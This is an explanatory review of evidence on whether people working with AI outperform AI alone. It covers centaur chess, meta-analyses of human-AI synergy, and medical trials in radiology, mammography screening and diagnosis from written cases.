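A more informative match would give a centaur and a machine the same engine, computers, databases and thinking time, so that the only difference was a person who could direct the centaur's analysis and overrule its moves. The machine should also have an automatic version of any useful routine, such as comparing several engines or searching again from promising positions. Otherwise the centaur might win because of a process that a program could carry out just as well.

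The match would also have to be very long. Suppose 98% of the games are draws, and the centaur wins three-quarters of the rest. An 800-game match would then have 784 draws, 12 wins for the centaur and 4 for the machine. Two equally good sides would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so even 800 games wouldn't settle the question. A championship final has at most 136 games, and at that rate only about three would not be draws, which is far too few to show which side is stronger.

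Organisers can get more information from each game by starting from positions in which one side is already better. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a contest between engines, does this and has each pair of engines play every opening twice, swapping sides. If the better side wins both games or both are draws, the engines tie. An engine that wins with the better side and draws with the worse side wins the pair. If a centaur and an engine tied nine pairs in ten, and the centaur again won three-quarters of the rest, 320 games would provide as much evidence as 800 from the normal starting position.

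The ICCF is also testing a change to the scoring instead of the openings. Nickel organised a tournament, starting in November 2025, in which a player who finishes a draw with more material gets more points than the opponent. This would separate the players more often, but extra material doesn't always bring a player closer to winning, as the useless extra pawn in Edwards's game shows.

In September 2025 the ICCF also began a trial with TCEC's unbalanced openings, which Tansel Turgut, one of the ten joint champions, helped propose. Bokar (2025), in *Exciting New ICCF & TCEC Collaboration*, says the aim is to make games more engaging and diverse. ICCF lists two groups of seven players, all rated above 2,500, with 42 games in total. The trial may show which centaurs are strongest, but it can't show whether they outperform an engine alone, because every player can use an engine and no engine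 is playing alone.

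## What do experiments with human-AI teams find on average?

In experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Nobody has yet held a chess match that makes this comparison properly, but researchers have made it many times with shorter tasks, such as classifying images, spotting fake reviews and predicting house prices.

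In a 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues started with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. These papers contain 106 experiments, but the review draws on 370 comparisons because many experiments tried several kinds of AI advice or scored the work in several ways.

### How the pairs did

The experiments measured success in different units, such as the percentage of right answers or a rating out of seven. To pool the results, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and people with AI average 5 points more than people without it, g is about 0.5. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

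On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the human-AI pairs scored 0.23 standard deviations below either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 below).

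The pairs also beat the AI alone by an average of 0.30, although the interval just includes zero. Pairs can beat both people and AI on average, yet lose on average to the better of the two, because which one is better varies between experiments. Suppose that in one experiment the person scores 60, the AI 80 and the pair 75, and in another the person scores 80, the AI 60 and the pair 82. The pairs average 78.5, which is above the average of 70 for both people and AI but below the 80 that the better of the two scores each time.

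An employer who doesn't know whether people or AI will be better at a task may therefore do well to use both. The loss of 0.23 is relative to always picking whichever is better, which would require testing people and AI separately first.

Of the 315 comparisons that involved decisions and measured accuracy, 140 (44%) showed synergy, meaning that the pair outperformed both the person and the AI, though some of these leads may be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that small experiments were more likely to be published if the AI had helped people, so the figure of 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs in the results for synergy.

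### Who was better alone

The results varied most with whether the person or the AI performed better alone. The table shows how far ahead or behind the pairs were, in Hedges' g.

| Comparisons | Number | Pair against the better of the two | Pair against person alone | Pair against AI alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 | −0.53 |
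| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.07 |

When the person was better alone, the pairs showed synergy of 0.46 (interval 0.28 to 0.65). When the AI was better alone, the pairs did worse than the AI, with synergy of −0.54 (interval −0.71 to −0.37). The AI was better in about two-thirds of the comparisons. If it had been better in only half, the same two estimates would average −0.04, which is almost no loss. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which tasks and AI systems researchers chose to study.

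The earlier examples of hotel reviews and birds fit this pattern. On the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the pairs 69%. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the pairs 90%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. A rough calculation supports this. If people's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, exactly one of the two is right on about 48% of the hotel reviews and 36% of the birds. If the pair is also right whenever both are right and wrong whenever both are wrong, people must have sided with the right answer in about 60% of those hotel cases and 86% of those bird cases to reach the pair's actual scores. Always siding with the AI would have been right in 69% of those hotel cases. People can often see from a photograph that the AI has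 named the wrong bird, but it's much harder to see that it has misjudged a review.

The type of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where people chose between options or gave a number, the pairs scored 0.27 lower than the better of the human and the AI working alone. In creation tasks, which called for open-ended responses such as a piece of writing, they scored 0.19 higher. That gain could be due to chance, since its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work, people supply the insight and AI can fill in the routine parts.

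The gain in creation tasks may have a simpler explanation. The pairs beat the AI alone by 1.07 but people alone by only 0.52, which suggests that people were usually better than the AI at these tasks. The gain may therefore be the same one seen when people working alone outperform the AI. If so, it tells us little about creative work with an AI that writes or draws better than its user.

### What happens when the AI gets better

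As AI improves, it will overtake people at more tasks. These results suggest that many pairs that now beat both the person and the AI will then lose to the AI. In the bird experiment, the pair was right 90% of the time, so a new model that was right 95% of the time would beat it unless people also did better with the new model. The AI would probably overtake the pair if the task stayed the same and people used the advice in the same way as before.

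But the two averages come from different experiments, so they don't show what happens on one task as its AI improves. People could also have avoided the loss of 0.54 by accepting every answer from the AI. The loss therefore reflects how they used the advice in these experiments, and they could learn to use it better.

The average for synergy rose from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues see this as possible progress and suggest that researchers were paying more attention to designs that produce synergy. Another probable reason is that researchers moved on to tasks that were harder for AI. Between 2020 and 2022, the pairs' lead over people alone changed little, from 0.64 to 0.58, while their result against the AI alone rose from −0.21 to 0.82. So the AI in the later experiments seems to have been weaker relative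 to the people, even though AI in general was improving quickly.

Employers can do the same by giving AI the work it has mastered and pairing people with it on harder work. Synergy would then last as long as people are still better at some harder tasks.

### Did people have a chance to learn?

Participants in these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 studies to see what each allowed participants to learn. The typical study lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 gave participants the right answer after each case.

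Someone who never sees the right answers has to guess how reliable the AI is. With feedback, a participant might notice that the AI is nearly always right about one kind of image and often wrong about another. Explanations of the AI's answers could help too, by showing which features the AI relied on, but participants need the right answers to check whether those features are any use. Vaccaro and colleagues had found that explanations made no difference on average. Berger and colleagues looked at whether that changed when people also had feedback:

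| What participants received | Estimated synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. Both intervals for people who had feedback include zero, so feedback may not have produced any synergy. The evidence that feedback makes a difference is weak overall and stronger when people also had explanations. But the interval for that difference runs from 0 to 0.94, and only 24 comparisons combined feedback with explanations.

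Berger and colleagues warn that their results are correlational. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose easier tasks or more motivated participants, which could explain the better results. When Berger and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies, one at a time, the effects stayed in the same direction. That is reassuring, but features that nobody recorded could still explain the results.

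The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, presents the reanalysis as a sign that the earlier verdict was "overly pessimistic". That goes further than the evidence allows. The reanalysis shows convincingly that most experiments tested people who were new to the task and to the AI, but not that experienced people would beat the AI.

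Feedback could also remove the loss without producing any gain. The easiest lesson for people working with a strong AI is to follow it, which brings the pair up to the AI's level but no higher. In the three studies with suitable records, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they had useful information to learn from. To outperform the AI, people also have to learn where it fails, and they will see few examples if it rarely fails.

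Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or missing. A manager who rejects a job applicant on an AI's advice may never find out how the applicant would have done.

Practice with AI may even leave people with less to contribute. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. AI help improved performance at first, but people who lost it after about ten minutes then did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The experiments were too short to show whether the effect lasts or builds up over years. If it builds up, experienced users might be better at judging the AI's reliability but worse at solving the problems themselves.

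### Dividing the work

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Usually both of them judged the whole case. Most human teams divide the work, as when a surgeon operates while an anaesthetist manages the anaesthesia. Experiments in which the person and the AI do the same work can't show how well they would do if they divided it.

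Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance:

- Physical therapists looked at an AI's analysis of each patient and told the system which features mattered. The AI then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI without the therapists' input and 75% for the therapists alone.
- An AI used learning to defer, classifying the images on which it expected to do better than a person and passing on the rest. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI and 67% for people.
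- An AI wrote summaries of online posts and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7. People writing without the AI scored 5.8, and the AI alone scored 4.7.

The therapists and the image classifiers both achieved synergy with an AI that was better than they were. But how the researchers divided the work mattered, and the editors might have done better if they had written the first draft themselves. Synergy averaged 0.22 across the three experiments, with an interval (−0.42 to 0.87) too wide to show whether dividing the work generally helps.

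### Experiments with generative AI

Most of the AI in the 2024 review could only classify or predict. Generative AI, which writes text or produces images, can do many more parts of a job, so it might make a better partner. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) tested this with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in their 2024 review. AI agents did most of the work, searching for papers, deciding which ones qualified and extracting the results.

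The results closely resemble the earlier ones. People with generative AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.61. They fell short of the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35, with an interval of −0.52 to −0.18. This shortfall is larger than the 0.23 in the earlier review, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance. Leaving out unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20.

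The result for synergy is based on much less evidence. Only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone, and they provide 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the analysis. These experiments may not be typical, because an AI is easiest to test alone on work it can finish alone. If so, the average leaves out many of the tasks in which people are most useful. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that their earlier review excluded any task that either the person or the AI could not do alone.

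In the later experiments, people and generative AI working alone performed about equally well on creation tasks, whereas people seem to have done clearly better in the earlier experiments. On decision tasks, the AI performed much better than people.

Experiments that divided the work between people and AI showed more synergy than those that didn't. If division of labour had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. However, the analysis covered many features of the experiments and did not correct for this. With a dozen unrelated features that had no effect, the chance of at least one such result would be about 31%. The finding is a good reason to run experiments that compare the two arrangements directly.

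The agents could also have made mistakes. A second AI system, from a different company, rechecked random samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and found no errors in the averages or sample sizes. The researchers did the human checks themselves, on equally small samples. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, it provides little evidence about the newest models.

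### The missing comparison

One well-known experiment shows how much can depend on testing the AI alone. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) studied 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. Participants spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who didn't know who had used AI then rated the proposals.

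Pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people working alone without AI, individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. So AI helped an individual at least as much as a human colleague did. AI also helped people outside their speciality. Technical staff without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference disappeared among staff who used AI.

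The experiment is strong evidence of augmentation, because it used experienced staff, real problems and random assignment. It doesn't show whether there was synergy, because no proposals came from the AI alone. Many participants kept more than 75% of the AI's text in their final proposals. They may have improved the results a lot by asking good questions and choosing among the answers, or GPT-4 might have done just as well without them. To find out, the researchers could have given GPT-4 the same problems and mixed its proposals in with the others for the experts to rate.

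A second person did seem to help produce the very best proposals. About 15% of proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with 8% from individuals with AI and 6% from individuals without it. The difference between pairs with AI and individuals with AI falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also conclude that human judgement remains valuable for choosing between ideas. Participants in their experiment came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time. This suggests that using AI made people worse at choosing, perhaps because it praised their ideas or because they understood its ideas less well than their own. But nobody asked the AI to choose, so we don't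 know whether people choose better than it does.

Two studies that did test AI alone found synergy. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* used a game in which players guess a hidden word, score more for guesses closer to it in meaning, and can see the best guess from earlier players. Groups of people and AI agents did better than groups of only people or only AI. Mixing different AI systems gave some of the same benefit, but less than including people. This is good evidence that the people contributed something other than variety, at least in this game. Seeing the best guess so far also gave players some of the feedback that most experiments withheld.

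The evidence from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) is harder to interpret. It extends the ChatBench results with a study of 667 people who solved reasoning problems. People's scores rose by an average of 16 percentage points with Llama-3.1-8B and 24 with GPT-4o. The study counts these gains as synergy, but they are only augmentation. It also reports that people with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, which is synergy.

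Yet Kong and colleagues found that ChatBench workers with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone. The two analyses may have used different questions or scored GPT-4o alone differently. A model's score can change with the wording of the question and the number of attempts it gets. Researchers who test AI alone can therefore still get the comparison wrong if they test a weaker version than an employer would use.

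Most popular AI benchmarks test a model with no human collaborator, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which proposes scoring the human-AI team instead. *CentaurEval* (2025) does this for programming, with tasks chosen so that neither people nor AI can do best alone. This makes it useful for comparing ways of working together, but it can't show how common synergy is, because it includes only tasks meant to require it. Those tasks will also have to be replaced as AI learns to do them alone.

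*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, August 2026) takes a cheaper approach by replacing the human worker with an AI model. On seven tasks based on real work, a stronger model writes advice for this weaker "worker" model, which then does the task. In a separate test, the stronger model does the task itself. Researchers can therefore check whether the model that does the best work also gives the best advice, and they can repeat the test as often as they like with a worker that doesn't get tired or learn from earlier attempts.

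However, a weaker model is a poor substitute for a person. It lacks the unrecorded knowledge that people pick up at work, and it may follow advice more readily than an experienced employee would. If language models resemble each other as closely as the image-recognition programs that Steyvers and colleagues studied, a weaker model may also give a stronger one less new evidence than an equally accurate person would.

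## Do doctors with AI do better than AI alone?

On written cases, doctors with AI usually do better than doctors without it but worse than the AI alone. The answer is less clear with real patients, because most trials compare doctors who use AI with doctors who don't, without testing the AI alone. Psychologists were already debating a version of this question in the 1950s, when the machine was a formula that could be worked out on paper.

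### Clinicians and formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a statistical formula. The formula did at least as well in every study. In one, the formula's inputs were vague impressions of the kind psychiatric staff formed in their daily work, and it still did much better than the staff. The staff evidently noticed useful things about patients but weighed them poorly.

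Later reviews mostly had similar results. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well.

Seeing a formula's answer can make clinicians more accurate but still leave them less accurate than the formula alone, even though clinicians could expect the combination to beat either. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes a study in which clinicians used intelligence test results to identify patients with progressive brain damage. Experienced clinicians were right 58% of the time on their own and 75% of the time when they saw the formula's answer before deciding. The formula alone was right 83% of the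 time.

Dawes and colleagues concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions. Some exceptions are justified, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, but more are mistaken. Dawes and colleagues thought that clinicians might do better than the formula if they overruled it less often, though nobody had tested this properly.

Formulas have a weaker record in ordinary medical diagnosis. In the few direct comparisons, simple scoring rules have rarely beaten doctors' judgement, and many of the differences come from how readily each method rules out disease. Ruling it out in fewer patients means missing fewer cases but testing more healthy people.

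### Chest X-rays

A modern image-reading program doesn't need a clinician to describe the patient first. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether such a program helps radiologists. In their experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. Each radiologist read some cases with the X-ray alone, some with the program's predictions added, some with the patient's clinical history added, and some with both the predictions and the history.

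The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it would assign the sick patient a higher probability of having the condition 85% of the time. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's judgement would raise this to 88%, so the radiologists had useful information that was missing from the AI's prediction.

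Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to them, but their average accuracy did not improve, and they took about 4% longer on each case. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average combines two opposite effects. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, but worse when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its proper weight, which is close to what Kong and colleagues estimated for the workers in ChatBench. The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent evidence, although it came from the X-ray they had just read, a mistake known as correlation neglect.

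Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%, and the AI's estimate is also 30%, based on the same shadow. The AI's estimate adds no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 30%. If the radiologist treated it as independent evidence and gave it full weight, the estimate would rise to 62%. With a quarter of the weight, it would rise to only about 38%. Underrating the AI therefore limits the harm from double-counting, and training that only taught radiologists to trust the AI more could make them worse at cases like this.

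Agarwal and colleagues propose assigning each case according to the AI's prediction. When the AI is confident that a condition is absent, it does better alone than a radiologist who has seen its prediction. When it is unsure, a radiologist does better without it. They worked out the best division for one common finding, a cloudy area in the lungs. Compared with giving every case to an unassisted radiologist, this division reduced harmful mistakes and saved about half of the $10 cost of each reading. If missing the condition was very harmful, radiologists took part in about half the cases, and in most of those they worked without the AI.

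This plan depends on people continuing to make the same mistakes. If radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own judgment ideally, many more cases would go to a radiologist and the AI together. The radiologists saw 50 examples of the AI's predictions beforehand, but they got no practice with feedback. The AI was an academic program from 2019 that could not read the patient's history. A program that could read it would have some of the evidence that now makes radiologists useful, though privacy rules make such records hard to collect for training.

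### Breast cancer screening

The radiologists in that experiment knew they were reading old cases and that no patient would be affected. Sweden's MASAI trial tested AI on women who had come for breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard reading or to a system in which an AI first scored each image for risk. One radiologist then read the lower-risk images and two read the higher-risk ones, with the AI marking anything suspicious.

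Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI support found 29% more cancers and needed 44% less reading than the old system. The old system used two readers for each woman, so 100 women needed 200 readings. A 44% cut leaves 112, so about 88 of the women have one reader instead of two.

The final results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. These tend to be aggressive, and a good screening programme has few of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 without it (93 cases). Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

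ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that the AI reduces diagnoses in the following years by 12%. The trial doesn't establish that. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that the new system was no more than 20% worse, and it only just passed that test. The evidence that radiologists with AI find more cancers at screening is much stronger.

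Radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, based on the published percentages, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Most of the 76 extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives later, or some may have grown so slowly that the women never needed treatment. Two years of follow-up isn't enough to tell these possibilities apart.

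MASAI shows that AI can save radiologists' time without making screening less safe, and the AI probably improves screening too. The trial is good evidence of augmentation, but it can't show synergy, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the AI alone.

An earlier Swedish study comes closer to that comparison. Dembrower and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women. They then counted the cancers that each combination of readers would have found:

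| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---:|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

A radiologist therefore added 15 cancers to the AI's total. This is some of the best evidence from real patients that a person can improve on a strong AI. The radiologist and the AI read separately, and either could flag a case, so neither reading could suppress a correct flag from the other. However, a second reader who can only add flags will nearly always find more cancers, and a second AI might have found some of the same 15. Radiologists also discussed the flagged cases before recalling anyone, so even the "AI alone" results depended partly on human judgment to avoid false alarms.

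### Diagnosis from written cases

Most studies of language models in medicine use vignettes, short written descriptions of a patient's symptoms, history and test results. In the best-known early trial, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six vignettes. Half the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, reports median scores of 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

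*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another review, adds that the true effect of giving doctors GPT-4 could be anywhere from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain, and that the comparison with GPT-4 alone was exploratory. In a second trial, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five vignettes. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, but they spent about two minutes longer on each case.

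Doctors in the first trial could ignore GPT-4 or ask it only narrow questions. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial with a more systematic collaboration. The clinician and the AI each diagnosed the case independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each point. Some of the 70 clinicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards. The table shows these results alongside the earlier ones, but the scores in different rows measure different things.

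| Experiment | Clinicians without the machine | Clinicians with the machine | Machine alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Brain damage, experienced clinicians, described by Dawes and colleagues | 58% | 75% | 83% |
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, AI's opinion first | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, AI's opinion second | 75% | 82% | 90% |

Clinicians who used the more systematic method did clearly better than unaided clinicians. The remaining gap between the aided clinicians and the AI could be due to chance. To beat the AI, clinicians would still have to correct some of its mistakes without overriding its correct answers.

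The way an AI presents its advice affects how well doctors can tell when to follow it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model, and changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by nearly five to one. When the physician was wrong and the model right, the physician accepted the correction 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. But when the physician was right and the model wrong, a supporting citation cut the share who kept their own answer from 92% to 35%.

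The physicians seem to have treated a citation as a sign that the advice was correct, even when it was wrong. If the citations caused these changes, then by these figures they help only when the model has at least four chances to correct a physician for every three to mislead one. Citations therefore suit a strong model better than a weak one, and they make it harder for doctors to correct either model's mistakes. Presentation also mattered in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of radiology cases. Physicians with a model's advice did better overall, but neither a plain answer nor a list of possible diagnoses produced a clear gain by itself.

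### Advice on what to do next

Diagnosis is only part of a doctor's work, and vignettes are tidier than medical records. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) used 100 real written requests for advice from general doctors to specialists, with the missing context and irrelevant details of ordinary practice. Specialists rated more than 4,000 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much each would help or harm the patient.

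In one study, 101 American general physicians each wrote plans for six cases. For two cases they could use only conventional references, for two they could chat with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. Plans scored higher if they included the right actions and left out the wrong ones, and errors that could cause severe harm counted more.

Doctors with AI scored higher than doctors without it, but below leading language models alone. When doctors used the chat, they exchanged only 1.8 messages with GPT-5.4 on average, and they often left its good recommendations out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the doctors had included those recommendations, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors and GPT-5.4 as the doctors had used it.

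The doctors must therefore have thought of some good actions that GPT-5.4 had not. This is strong evidence that they had something to contribute, but it does not show synergy, because the calculation adds only recommendations that specialists had already judged to be good. A doctor in a clinic does not have those judgments and might also add some of the AI's bad suggestions.

One reason to still expect teams to do well at this kind of work is that more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions. A doctor has to overrule the AI to correct a wrong diagnosis, but only has to add something to repair an omission. The doctor's and the AI's lists will usually be more complete together than either is alone. The weaker AI systems also left plenty to repair. Depending on the system, the AI's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

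Microsoft's newest diagnostic system simulates a panel of experts who diagnose a patient step by step, choosing which tests to order. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026) adds that the tests it chose had a lower estimated cost. These results compare the AI alone with doctors alone, so they don't show what a doctor could add to the AI.

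The Microsoft cases were simulations, and the score of an AI "alone" on written cases always includes some human work. Before anyone can write a vignette, a doctor or nurse has to question the patient, examine them, and decide which details to record. If the patient forgets to mention a drug and nobody asks about it, the AI can't take it into account. Wu and colleagues also found that every model did worse when they changed case details that should not have affected the advice. An AI that beats doctors on vignettes may therefore be better at reasoning from a good description, but a clinic still needs someone to write that description. Few experiments have measured this division of labour.

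### Pooling diagnoses by formula

Doctors who use AI badly might still improve diagnoses if they didn't have to decide when to trust it. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) collected 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had made for 2,133 vignettes on an online platform, and gave the same vignettes to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The physicians and the models didn't see each other's answers.

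Each physician or model could list several diagnoses in order of likelihood. A first choice earned one point, a second choice half a point, a third choice a third of a point, and so on. The researchers weighted each source's points according to its accuracy on other cases, then added up the points for each diagnosis. Suppose a doctor and two models have equal weights. The doctor puts a blood clot first. One model puts pneumonia first and the other heart failure, but both put a clot second. The clot gets two points and the others get one each, so the pooled answer is the doctor's, although neither model ranked it first.

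Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and the five pooled outperformed 85% of physicians. Yet adding a single physician to any one model, or to all five, improved accuracy. Groups that mixed physicians and models also outperformed both physician-only and model-only groups.

Pooling the physicians' and models' diagnoses worked because they made different mistakes. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician had listed it, usually in first place. A single physician could therefore supply the missing answer in at least a tenth of all cases. Pooling also limits the harm from errors, because a wrong answer that nobody else shares gets few points.

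The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the gain will probably shrink as models improve. If a newer model missed the right diagnosis in only 5% of cases and a physician still caught 30% of those, pooling could raise accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. Hospitals would have to decide whether that was worth a physician's time on every case. They might prefer to ask a physician only when several models disagree. The method also requires people to list their answers in a standard form, and Zöller and colleagues have shown that it works for vignettes but not yet that it works for patients whose diagnosis changes as new results arrive.

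### Does using AI erode doctors' skill?

Doctors may add less to AI than they do now if they stop practising without it. The strongest evidence from patients so far is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctors began to use an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The study compared colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before it was introduced and in the three months after.

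Before they started using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found one in only 22.4% of patients when working without the AI. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention and searched less carefully without it.

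But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things changed at the same time. The doctors performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first, and rushed doctors may miss more. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than they had found without it in the first period. Either their skills had fallen by more than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each done thousands of these procedures to lose much skill.

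The study is a reason for concern but not proof of lasting harm. It fits with the short experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which people did worse after losing AI help than people who had never had it. If the effect is real, it would make AI look more helpful over time, because the unaided doctors in later trials would be worse. It would also weaken the case for keeping a doctor to catch the AI's mistakes. Hospitals could reduce the risk by having doctors do some cases without AI. Agarwal and colleagues' proposal to divide cases between radiologists and AI would also give radiologists this practice, but mainly on cases that are difficult for the AI, and trainees may need easy ones first.

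### Why hospitals still want radiologists

AI has not yet reduced the demand for radiologists, although it has been reading images well for years. *The algorithm will see you now* (Mousa, 2025) reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, nine years after Hinton advised against training more radiologists. Average pay was 48% higher than in 2015, though inflation accounts for most of that.

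One reason is that radiologists spend most of their time on work other than reading images. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as talking to other doctors and patients, supervising scans and teaching. If AI reduced all image reading by 44%, as it reduced mammogram reading in MASAI, it would save about 16% of a radiologist's time. A 19% rise in demand would be enough to use up that time. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a radiologist and an AI may be substitutes for reading a particular scan but complements in the job as a whole.

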